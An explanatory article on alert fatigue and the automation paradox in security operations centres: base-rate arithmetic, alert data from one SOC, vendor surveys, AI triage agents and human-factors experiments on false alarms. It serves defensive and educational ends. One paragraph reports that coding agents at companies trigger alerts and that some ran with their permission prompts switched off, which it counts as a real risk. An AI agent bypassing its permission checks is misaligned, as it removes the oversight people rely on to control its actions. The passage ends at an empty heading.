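# Alert fatigue and the automation paradox in AI-assisted security monitoring

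## What are alert fatigue and the automation paradox?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Detection tools send alerts about activity that may be an attack, and analysts decide whether it is one. Alert fatigue is the decline in analysts' attention and care when they handle too many alerts, most of them false. The automation paradox is an older problem that also occurs outside security. As automation improves, the people supervising it become less able to catch its remaining errors. AI is relevant to both problems because SOCs adopt it to reduce the number of alerts, and people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

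Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire an outside provider. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, five of which belonged to such providers. A provider's analysts typically monitor and report, and the customer decides how to respond to an attack. A survey of 119 publications by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describes how work passes up through tiers in a SOC. Tier 1 analysts do triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders.

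### The path of one alert

Suppose an employee's account logs in to Microsoft 365 from Manchester at 09:02 and from Singapore at 09:11. Nobody can travel that far in nine minutes, so either a second person has her password or one of the locations is misleading. Practitioners call this pattern "impossible travel".

Each login leaves a record in an audit log, with the account, the time, the internet address and the program that connected. The log goes to the SOC's central log system, called a SIEM ("security information and event management"), along with logs from firewalls, laptops and servers. If a machine's logs aren't connected, the SIEM can't use them to detect an attack. Logs also arrive in different formats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one product that writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". Clocks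 in different time zones need aligning too.

A detection rule then searches the collected records. For example, *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location*, a rule from the SIEM vendor Elastic, runs every five minutes over the last 15 minutes of Microsoft 365 logs. It ignores failed logins and raises a medium-severity alert when one account has logged in from two countries. The alert reaches the Tier 1 queue a few minutes after the Singapore login.

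The analyst who opens the alert usually checks the user, the two locations, the internet provider behind each address, and whether the device and program fit the user's habits. Harmless explanations are common. The employee may be using a VPN, which sends her traffic through a server elsewhere, so the log shows the server's country instead of hers. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes another, in which a phone stays connected to the company's mail service while its owner flies abroad and then reconnects on landing.

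Much of the information an analyst needs to judge an alert is not in the alert itself, a point Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees made repeatedly. One had learned to look up a customer's working hours first, after being misled by a network that went quiet on a Friday. Another team spent time investigating a suspicious stream of outgoing connections before discovering that the customer had just bought the company at the other end.

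If the Singapore address belongs to the company's VPN, Microsoft advises the analyst to dismiss the alert and register the address range so that the system recognises it next time. If the location is an unlikely one for this user, Microsoft advises suspending the account and resetting the password. Somebody then has to find out what the intruder did. A large download from the new location would be a bad sign.

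### Right and wrong alerts, and two "false alarm rates"

A rule can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the invented figures below, the rule examines 10,000 pairs of logins, 20 of which involve an attacker.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule raises an alert | 15 (true positives) | 85 (false positives) | 100 |
| Rule stays silent | 5 (false negatives) | 9,895 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
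| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, here 15 of 100, or 15%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the rule catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The analyst works only on the items in the top row. The five false negatives create no work for anyone that day, though they may later.

The 85 false positives are about 0.85% of the 9,980 harmless events, which is the false-positive rate, and 85% of all alerts, which is the false-alarm share. Writers on security use the phrase "false alarm rate" for both. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses it both ways. He defines the term as the probability of an alarm given harmless activity, but a page later writes of "a 50% false alarm rate, with a total of 100 alarms", which can only be a share of alarms. Two later papers also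 use it for the share of alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared analysts working at rates of 50% and 86%, and *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on a platform for such experiments, puts the rates of intrusion detection systems above 95%. A vendor who advertises under 1% and an analyst who complains of 85% may both be correctly describing the same tool. The two figures differ so much because attacks are rare among events.

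A false-positive rate is close to useless in this field without its denominator, which can change when software screens alerts instead of raw events. Ndichu and colleagues, for example, calculate the rate as the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. In the table, that denominator would be 85, not 9,980.

The term "false positive" is used loosely. One practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", a remark that gave their paper its title. The figure is one analyst's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues argue that most of those alarms were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, rules that look for outdated versions of Java correctly find them in companies that knowingly keep them. The distinction is not always clear. Another interviewee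 had a customer who apparently sold folding "drop tables", and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Those alerts could be classed as benign triggers or blamed on a poor rule.

Microsoft's guide is also inconsistent on this point. It has a separate class for alerts on "suspicious but not malicious" activity. An alert about a known traveller belongs in that class if it concerns an unusual country, but counts as a false positive if it concerns impossible travel. The distinction between false positives and benign triggers matters in practice because a better detection method may do little about benign triggers. To handle those, the SOC needs knowledge of the organisation, such as a current list of its VPN addresses.

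### Where AI enters

AI can help decide whether to raise an alert in the first place. The Elastic rule applies the same test to everyone, whereas Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a system that learns a new user's pattern over seven days, then compares each session with past activity on more than 30 risk indicators. At the low setting of a slider, the system suppresses alerts from places the user often visits, and at the high setting it lets them through. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, a 2022 post by a Microsoft employee under the name assafyatziv, explains that before raising an alert, the software groups a user's activity in each country into a "visit", classifies both visits as normal or suspicious, and drops the case if both look normal. Microsoft reports that changes of this kind, together with excluding failed logins, reduced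 false positives by almost 75%, but the post includes no figure for attacks missed as a result.

Ndichu and colleagues set detection aside and deal with what happens to alerts that already exist. They divide this screening work into four stages.

The first is filtering, where a model, often trained on analysts' past decisions, removes alerts before they reach the queue. The aim is to suppress at least a target share of alerts while losing as few real attacks as possible. According to the survey, the typical tolerance in production is a loss of under 2% of real attacks. A filter might drop the Singapore alert because the employee connects through the same address every week.

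The next step, triage and prioritisation, ranks the remaining alerts. Severity labels are a poor guide by themselves, so these systems add context, such as how important the machine is or what privileges the account holds. For example, an unusual login to an administrator's account should rank above one to an intern's.

Correlation groups related alerts into a single incident. A phishing email on Monday, an impossible-travel login on Tuesday and a bulk download that evening may each look minor, and an analyst who sees them separately among 200 other alerts may well close all three. Seen together, they suggest an attack. Grouping also shortens the queue, since one incident can replace hundreds of alerts.

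The fourth stage, generative augmentation, uses large language models to summarise, explain and investigate, and it can support any of the other stages. The models can serve as a co-pilot, which gathers, explains or drafts while the analyst decides, or as a triage agent, which gathers the evidence and reaches a verdict by itself. Dropzone AI, which sells a triage agent, has published an example of its agent handling a travel alert. The agent traced the addresses to a mobile carrier, reviewed 30 days of the user's history, found meetings in Denver in the calendar, and closed the alert as a false positive within minutes, with no analyst involved. A careful Tier 1 analyst would do the same work more slowly. However, this is a single case chosen by the vendor, so it is little evidence of how often such an agent gets the answer wrong.

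The research behind these stages is uneven. Few of the survey's 87 core studies took place in working SOCs. For the correlation stage, nine of the 11 studies that Ndichu and colleagues treat as representative use one family of datasets from DARPA, the American military research agency. According to the survey, the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

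### Why the two problems pull against each other

Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of alert fatigue, which are the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the false-positive rate of the analysts' labels, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds a limit it has set. Only the third directly measures a change in the analyst, though. The undecided share, for example, can rise because an attentive team is understaffed. The survey also lists habits that analysts fall into under the load, such as writing blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or skimming by severity and trusting the tool's score. The proportion of false alarms matters as well as the volume of alerts. Axelsson expected in 1999 that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore them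 all, even if there were few enough to investigate every one.

The automation paradox, by contrast, arises when a tool is usually right. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument, about industrial control rooms, that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the rare failures. In a SOC, the danger is partly lost practice and partly automation bias, which means accepting a tool's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that a badly configured SIEM can miss real attacks while the team has come to rely on its alerts. The team can then mistake an empty alert queue for a sign that the network is safe.

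Cutting false alarms reduces alert fatigue but can worsen the automation paradox. In the table's example of 100 alerts, an AI filter might close 80 of the 85 false ones and, by mistake, one of the 15 real ones. That would leave a Tier 1 analyst with a much easier queue of 19 alerts, 14 of them real. But to catch the filter's mistake, someone would have to review 81 closed alerts to find one attack, whereas roughly one in seven alerts in the original queue was an attack. If the filter improved until it lost only one real attack in 50, the limit of the tolerance that Ndichu and colleagues report, the reviewer would see about 270 correct closures for every wrong one, and approving them all unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

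Microsoft has already made this kind of trade-off with impossible travel. Microsoft staff told a customer in a written reply that, since May 2023, its Defender product has raised alerts for such behaviour when it coincides with other signs of attack. The Manchester and Singapore logins might therefore never reach a queue on their own, which spares analysts many alerts about colleagues on business trips. But an intruder who uses a stolen password and does nothing else unusual might not reach a queue either. The staff also encouraged customers to report attacks that the system misses, but customers first have to learn of those attacks some other way.

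## Why are most security alerts false, even from accurate tools?

A detection tool can classify 99.9% of events correctly and still raise alerts that are nearly all false, because attacks are so rare among the events it checks. Statisticians call overlooking that rarity the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explains it with a medical test. If the test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

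### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Let b be the base rate (here, the share of all events that are real attacks), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Attacks that the tool flags make up b × r of all events, and harmless events that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Bayes' rule then gives the precision, which is the probability that an alert concerns a real attack:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

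Suppose an organisation logs 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious, and its detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 18 of the 20 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,980 harmless events, or about 1,000. The table shows what happens if the detector improves.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
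| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Perfect recall makes almost no difference to precision. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold helps a great deal, but 85% of alerts are still false. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 55,000. Overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable the alerts are, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.998% of events.

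Axelsson's own example has the same base rate. He imagined a small installation with one security officer and a few tens of workstations that produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, make 20 of those records malicious. He concluded that the false-positive rate had to be around one in 100,000. At that rate, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

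Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were guesses, and he treated all intrusions as one kind of event. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs are far off. With ten times as many attacks, the detector in the table's top row would still raise more than five false alerts for every true one. When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high. The best of the detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to meeting it, but one of the main tests used simulated traffic, so he left open how well they would work on real networks.

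Combining evidence from several detectors can increase the share of alerts that are real. Suppose a second detector catches half of all attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, and its errors are independent of those of the detector in the top row. Alerting only when both fire would leave nine real attacks and ten false alarms. This queue is far better, but it omits 11 of the 20 attacks. Real detectors also often make the same errors. For example, both may well flag the same backup job.

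Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that ranks alerts instead of discarding them. An alert moves up the queue if, for example, several different rules have fired on the same machine or the alert type is rare. Across eight datasets, this method ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity. However, only one of the five environments behind the datasets was a real company network. The measure also does not depend on the base rate, so when true alerts are rare, a ranking can score well and still have many false alerts near the top.

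### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

SOCs rarely share their alert data with outsiders. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, generated the alerts between 2018 and 2022. The researchers also had the SOC's forensic reports on the 11 successful attacks in that period.

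To find out why alerts fired, the researchers focused on the 578 days from December 2020, after the SOC had begun blocking some suspicious addresses automatically. They matched alerts to successful attacks by internet address and date. They used the automatic blocks to identify failed attempts, excluding those that turned out to be harmless. Two SOC analysts then helped them identify benign triggers in each category of alert, counting only clear cases.

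| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% is an average over 19 months, not a typical daily rate. Three attacks produced all 1,114 true alerts, and one attack in November 2021 produced 1,101 of them. The intruder entered a database through an account with no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines, which repeatedly set off alerts. Without that incident, there would have been 13 true alerts in 14.4 million.

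The figure also isn't Zeek's precision, because Yang and colleagues count only successful intrusions as "true attacks." The 27% of alerts about failed attempts also concerned real malicious activity, nearly all of it scans of the network for a way in. Zeek was correct to flag them, but an analyst had nothing useful to do about them. A bank's figures could be quite different, because the research centre accepts connections from anywhere in the world, which invites scanning, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual laptops and servers.

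Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% as modern confirmation of Axelsson's argument. The figure is consistent with that argument, but it is a share of alerts, while Axelsson's base rate is a share of events. It is therefore more relevant to whatever screens the alerts next. If an AI tool had kept all 1,114 true alerts and correctly dismissed 99% of the others, it would still have passed on about 144,000 alerts that needed no action, more than 99% of the remaining queue. But the queue would have shrunk from 25,000 alerts a day to about 250, which nine people might manage.

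Four of the 11 successful attacks set off no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. The 3.4 million unexplained alerts may include more attacks that nobody recognised.

### Alerts that a better detector would not remove

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed practitioners who distinguished benign triggers, in which a tool correctly matches legitimate activity, from false alarms, in which the tool makes a mistake and there is no security-related event. One practitioner said that the activity behind a benign trigger can look exactly like that of particular malware. The same practitioner estimated from experience, without a count, that most alerts were benign triggers.

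A rule's author can correct a false alarm once for every customer, but a benign trigger needs someone who knows the site, because the detector's only input is the recorded event. If a company's own vulnerability scanner and an intruder's scanner leave identical records, the detector must flag both or neither. More training on the same records cannot separate them, and silencing the alert for the company's scanner also silences it for the intruder's. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of publicly shared detection rules, likewise observes that maintainers often cannot make a noisy rule more precise because the two cases look the same in the record.

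A tool's false-positive rate also depends on where it is used. A vendor can measure a rate of 0.01% on test traffic, and a customer can see ten times that because its staff do more things that resemble attacks.

A few facts about the site can sometimes explain an enormous number of alerts. In Yang and colleagues' data, three causes account for more than 90% of the benign triggers:

- 2.7 million alerts came from outside firms that the centre had engaged to test its defences.
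- 2.6 million were mostly notices that logging had failed.
- 1.4 million arose because partner organisations' websites ran on the centre's own addresses.

The logging notices are an odd fit among benign triggers because they do not concern security events. Without them, benign triggers would fall from 49% of alerts to about 38%.

Such facts can be hard to gather. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that were scanning other machines for no documented reason. Some belonged to web crawlers or other departments' scanners, and some to scanners that SOC members had set up themselves. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a SOC member's test of the blocking system. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desk could not explain. It came from a new security tool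 that somebody had installed without telling either team.

Microsoft's data suggest that benign triggers are common in businesses too. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) analysed incidents that customers' own analysts had graded. Across 12 regions, analysts marked 19% as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as "benign positives". The 19% is not directly comparable with the 0.01% figure, because grouping can combine a thousand repeated alerts into one incident. Many incidents are also never graded, and Microsoft capped the number of similar examples, which removes some of the most repetitive noise.

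Analysts also distinguish inconsistently between the two harmless classes. Microsoft trained a model to predict analysts' grades, and 81% of its errors involved the benign class in the one region that Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues examined closely. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to classify similar incidents differently even within one SOC.

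### What the industry surveys count

Most published figures on alert volume come from companies that sell products to address it. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarises the results. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 practitioners for a report covered in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026). Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, had ViB survey 250 people. Prophet's director of product marketing, Kohgadai (2026), presents the findings in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, and the company's *AI SOC Statistics* gives its figures for 2025.

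| Survey | Alerts per day | Alerts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 2,992 on average | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | about 100 (median), near 1,000 (mean) | 28% on average |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 960 on average, 3,181 at large enterprises | about 40% |

The surveys disagree partly because a few very large organisations can pull up an average. In Prophet's 2026 survey, they made the mean roughly ten times the median. A survey with more large organisations will report a higher mean, and an average of 3,000 or 4,000 may describe few of the companies surveyed. The trend is also uncertain. Vectra's respondents reported an average about a fifth lower than the previous year's 3,832.

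Respondents also seem to mean different things by "investigate". In the Ponemon survey, an average of seven people handle the alerts and investigate 37% of them, or about 1,600 a day. If all seven did nothing else for eight hours, each alert would get about two minutes, but Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. It is also unclear whether Vectra's term "unaddressed" includes alerts that software closes automatically. The matching 63% in two of the surveys is therefore weak corroboration, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* just repeats the Vectra figure.

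The reported volume also depends on whether one counts incidents or alerts. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in one week, or over 2,000 a day, from just one of a company's tools, and six rules produced all of them.

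Figures can also change when one source cites another. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI in SOCs, rightly warns that no standard benchmark for alert volume exists. It then states that the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day and that the largest "approach 1,000". Prophet's survey reports the same two numbers, but gives 1,000 as the mean across all organisations, so the largest must receive far more. The paper appears to have misread the survey, and it uses 1,000 alerts a day as its baseline for a large enterprise.

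*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), published by the training organisation SANS, gives figures close to the vendors' higher ones, with more than 3,000 alerts a day and nearly half uninvestigated in many organisations. The surveys cannot establish a typical alert volume, but together they suggest that many SOCs leave a substantial minority of their alerts uninvestigated, and that some leave most of them uninvestigated.

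Evidence on what share of alerts are false is even thinner. In a small survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one practitioner found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. Uetz and colleagues collected reports from SOCs that had adopted risk-based alerting. One SOC cut its share of false alerts from 78% to 48%, and another raised its share of true alerts from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues caution that these are success stories from practitioners' talks, yet two-thirds of the second SOC's alerts were still not true positives.

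### New noise from companies' own AI

Axelsson expected the base-rate problem to get worse because computers would produce more and more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Companies' adoption of AI tools is a recent example. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) first reported that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. The post appeared on 25 August on the website of Intezer, which sells automated triage.

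Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download software, much as intruders do. Many detection rules predate these agents and flag this behaviour as suspicious. At several Intezer customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program triggered an alert labelled "Ransomware Operations detected". Fishbein classifies 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 5.8% as real risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off. About 15 alerts (0.02%) were real attacks, and none of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent.

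The size of the rise is doubtful. Fishbein applies the 685% figure to AI-related alerts' share of all alerts in one place and to their number in another, then reports 18-fold growth in six months, although a 685% rise is slightly less than eightfold. Intezer also gained customers during the period, which would increase the number of alerts even if no single company saw more. The growth is plausible, but AI-related alerts were still only 73,000 of the 16.9 million that Intezer reviewed, or 0.43%, so they explain very little of the noise in today's queues.

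### Who pays for a false alarm

A vendor has reason to make its tool alert too often. Suppose a missed attack harms the vendor 1,000 times as much as a needless alert, through blame and lost customers. The vendor then does best if the tool alerts whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about one in 1,000, even though almost all alerts near that threshold will be false. The customer's analysts do most of the work of checking them.

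Alahmadi and colleagues argue that vendors have competed on detecting threats and paid less attention to false positives. Their interviewees complained of "loosely written" signatures, which signature writers keep broad to catch every variant of an attack. One engineer said that most analysts at outside providers are afraid of not raising an alarm with the customer, so they raise a lot of them to be safe. This evidence comes from people in seven SOCs who receive the alerts, and the study did not interview vendors about their reasons.

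There is also pressure to make rules less sensitive, since a noisy rule annoys people every day while a missed attack may never come to light. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to the public library of rules written in Sigma, a format that works with many SIEMs. When a rule is too noisy, maintainers usually add an exclusion, which stops it from firing in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raises an alert when somebody deletes important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender software kept setting it off, so in 2022 a maintainer exempted all machine accounts.

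Using an automated test that they had checked against hand-labelled changes, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force three years later. SOCs also switch off entire detection rules. Of Prophet's respondents, 40% had done so, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the alerts.

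People who maintain detection rules reduce false alerts by adding exclusions, but these often create blind spots. Many exclusions exempt a program based on its file path. In 64% of these, an attacker without special privileges could qualify for the exemption just by choosing the right filename.

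## What do false alarms and missed attacks do to an analyst's behaviour?

In experiments, a run of false alarms makes people slower to act on the next alarm and, in some conditions, likely to ignore it. Whether they ignore it depends heavily on whether they have the means and time to check it. People who learn that a tool misses things start to watch the raw data themselves. SOC analysts see false alarms every day but may never learn of a missed attack.

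### Three reasons to close an alert unread

An analyst who closes an alert without investigating it may have run out of time, may no longer trust alerts of that kind, or may be tired. People use "alert fatigue" for all three, and the closed ticket looks the same in each case.

Analysts may simply not have time to investigate every alert. If 300 alerts arrive during a shift and each takes ten minutes, three analysts working eight hours without a break can investigate 144. It then makes sense to start with the high-severity alerts, even for analysts who are fresh and trust every tool. If their manager wants an empty queue, they will have to close many alerts after a glance or write a rule that suppresses the noisiest type. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said that when a signature fires constantly, "nobody's got the time to review all of them". In the same researchers' survey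 of practitioners, 47% said they processed alerts by severity rating, and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal activity on the network.

Repeated false alarms can lead analysts to stop believing alerts, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. An analyst who has traced 200 impossible-travel alerts to the company VPN expects the next one to be the same, and may close it unread even on a quiet day. The analyst may then write a rule to suppress the whole class. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) gives the example of a submarine technician who watches a security display for nearly a thousand devices. Some alerts concern faults that the crew can't repair at sea, and others never clear. The technician learns which types are almost always harmless and ignores them, which is reasonable given the history but disastrous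 if a real attack arrives. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, so the example is only an illustration.

Tiredness would make an analyst less accurate late in a shift, even with a short queue and a trusted tool. A tired analyst may be tempted to rely on the severity label, which takes less effort than reading the logs, and to accept the first harmless explanation. Tiredness is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that tedious checking can cause "alarm burnout", but they used interviews, which can't measure a decline in accuracy.

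A team can fall behind on alerts because it is too small, even if its analysts are attentive, but writers often treat the backlog as evidence of the analysts' mental state. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 Vectra AI survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them, and they treat such figures as a sign that mental processing has collapsed under load. More staff would help an understaffed team, but would do much less for one that had stopped believing its alerts.

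A suppression rule can stay in place long after the busy week in which someone wrote it, whatever the reason for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain that maintainers of public detection rules choose exclusions because the alternatives are worse. Maintainers rarely have the authority to stop the harmless activity, rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, lowering its severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting it gives up the coverage. An exclusion is quick to add, but nobody is responsible for removing it, which requires finding out why it exists and whether anything now depends on it. Exclusions lasted about as long whether the rule was the library's only one for an attack technique or one of several.

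### How much evidence to demand

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell attacks from harmless activity, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before calling something an attack. A count of errors reflects both, so two analysts with the same sensitivity can have very different records if one escalates on slight suspicion and the other waits for strong evidence.

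Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely it is to come from an attack than from harmless activity. Let p be the share of alerts that are real attacks. Escalating is the better choice when L exceeds

β = ((1 − p) / p) × ((V_close + C_needless) / (V_catch + C_miss))

V_close and V_catch are the values of closing a harmless alert and escalating an attack. C_needless and C_miss are the losses from a needless escalation and a missed attack. The analyst should demand more evidence before escalating as attacks get rarer, because the first fraction grows, and less as the loss from a miss increases, because the second shrinks.

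Suppose that the second fraction is 1/20, because a miss matters far more than a needless escalation. Suppose also that the evidence for harmless alerts and for attacks follows two bell curves of equal width whose peaks are two standard deviations apart. That distance, written d′, is the usual measure of sensitivity. An analyst who always uses the best criterion then gets these results:

| Share of alerts that are real | β | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
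|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 99% | 69% |
| 15% | 0.28 | 95% | 36% |
| 1% | 5 | 58% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 17% | 0.2% |

The analyst's skill is the same in every row. As attacks get rarer, an analyst following the best policy misses a larger share of them, because catching the rest would require too many needless escalations. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they call this the prevalence effect. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't prove that an analyst has become careless or tired.

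The strength of evidence an analyst should require before escalating an alert (the criterion) depends on whose losses are counted. If 1% of alerts were real and a miss did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless escalation, an analyst should escalate even when the evidence points somewhat towards a harmless cause. Analysts at outside providers escalate on weaker evidence because they fear failing to warn a customer, while a manager who counts closed tickets pushes analysts to require stronger evidence. Weighing losses this way makes a blanket suppression rule harder to defend than a strict criterion, because the rule closes the alert however strong the evidence is.

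Loss of belief mainly raises the criterion. Hurry and tiredness probably reduce sensitivity as well, because the analyst takes in less of the evidence.

### Ignoring alarms and checking them

Four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, help to separate disbelief from lack of time. The 256 participants, mostly or all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers, and participants decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the true error figures.

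Participants in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was correct. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, 16 of 35 participants ended up ignoring at least 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Participants lost the same number of points for ignoring a correct alarm as for responding to a false one, so the cry-wolf response of ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were correct. When 30% of alarms are correct, ignoring them all gives the right answer 70% of the time, whereas responding to a random 30% gives the right answer only 58% of the time.

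The second experiment let participants check an alarm against reliable data, and each check took them away from the arithmetic for about eight seconds. Participants ignored almost no alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were correct, they made the right decision only 82% of the time, partly because they accepted more alarms without checking. In the third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and the results changed little.

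The fourth experiment added another task, which had more effect. When 90% of alarms were false, three of the 12 participants now ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Checking was still the most common response when 70% were false.

In these experiments, people who disbelieved an alarm rarely ignored it if they could check it quickly, but they sometimes did when they also had a heavy workload. SOC analysts can usually check an alert, but checking takes longer than eight seconds and isn't always conclusive. The experiments were also short, and no participant had spent months closing the same harmless alert.

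### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when a tool raises an alarm, from reliance, which means relaxing when the tool is silent. An analyst complies by promptly investigating each new alert, and relies on the tool by not searching the logs when the queue is empty. The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

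*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. Each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never sounded falsely.

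As expected, participants with the miss-prone alarm responded to it in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but tracked the target less well because they kept checking the gauge.

The false alarms did more damage. Participants took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, whereas the group with no alarm took 0.9 seconds to notice a failure. Their tracking also suffered while the alarm was silent, even though this alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are obvious and annoying, and may convince people that the tool is unreliable in general. However, each group had only about eight people, and the alarm sounded in 90% of trials, so lower error rates might not have this effect.

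In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found a clearer separation between the effects of false alarms and misses. In the three groups where silence was right at least 86% of the time, participants almost never intervened without an alarm, even though 50% to 90% of the alarms were false. When participants could check, however, a few misses made a large difference. They checked almost none of the silent cases in the group where silence was right 98% of the time, but about 40% in the group where it was right 93% of the time. False alarms therefore reduced compliance in both studies but reliance in only one, and neither study gives clear evidence that misses reduce compliance.

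These participants knew about the misses because Dixon and colleagues' screen flashed red or green after every trial, and Manzey and colleagues told people the error rates. An analyst gets no such signal when a detection rule fails to fire, and analysts can't learn to rely less on a silent tool from misses that nobody notices. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

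### An experiment with security alerts

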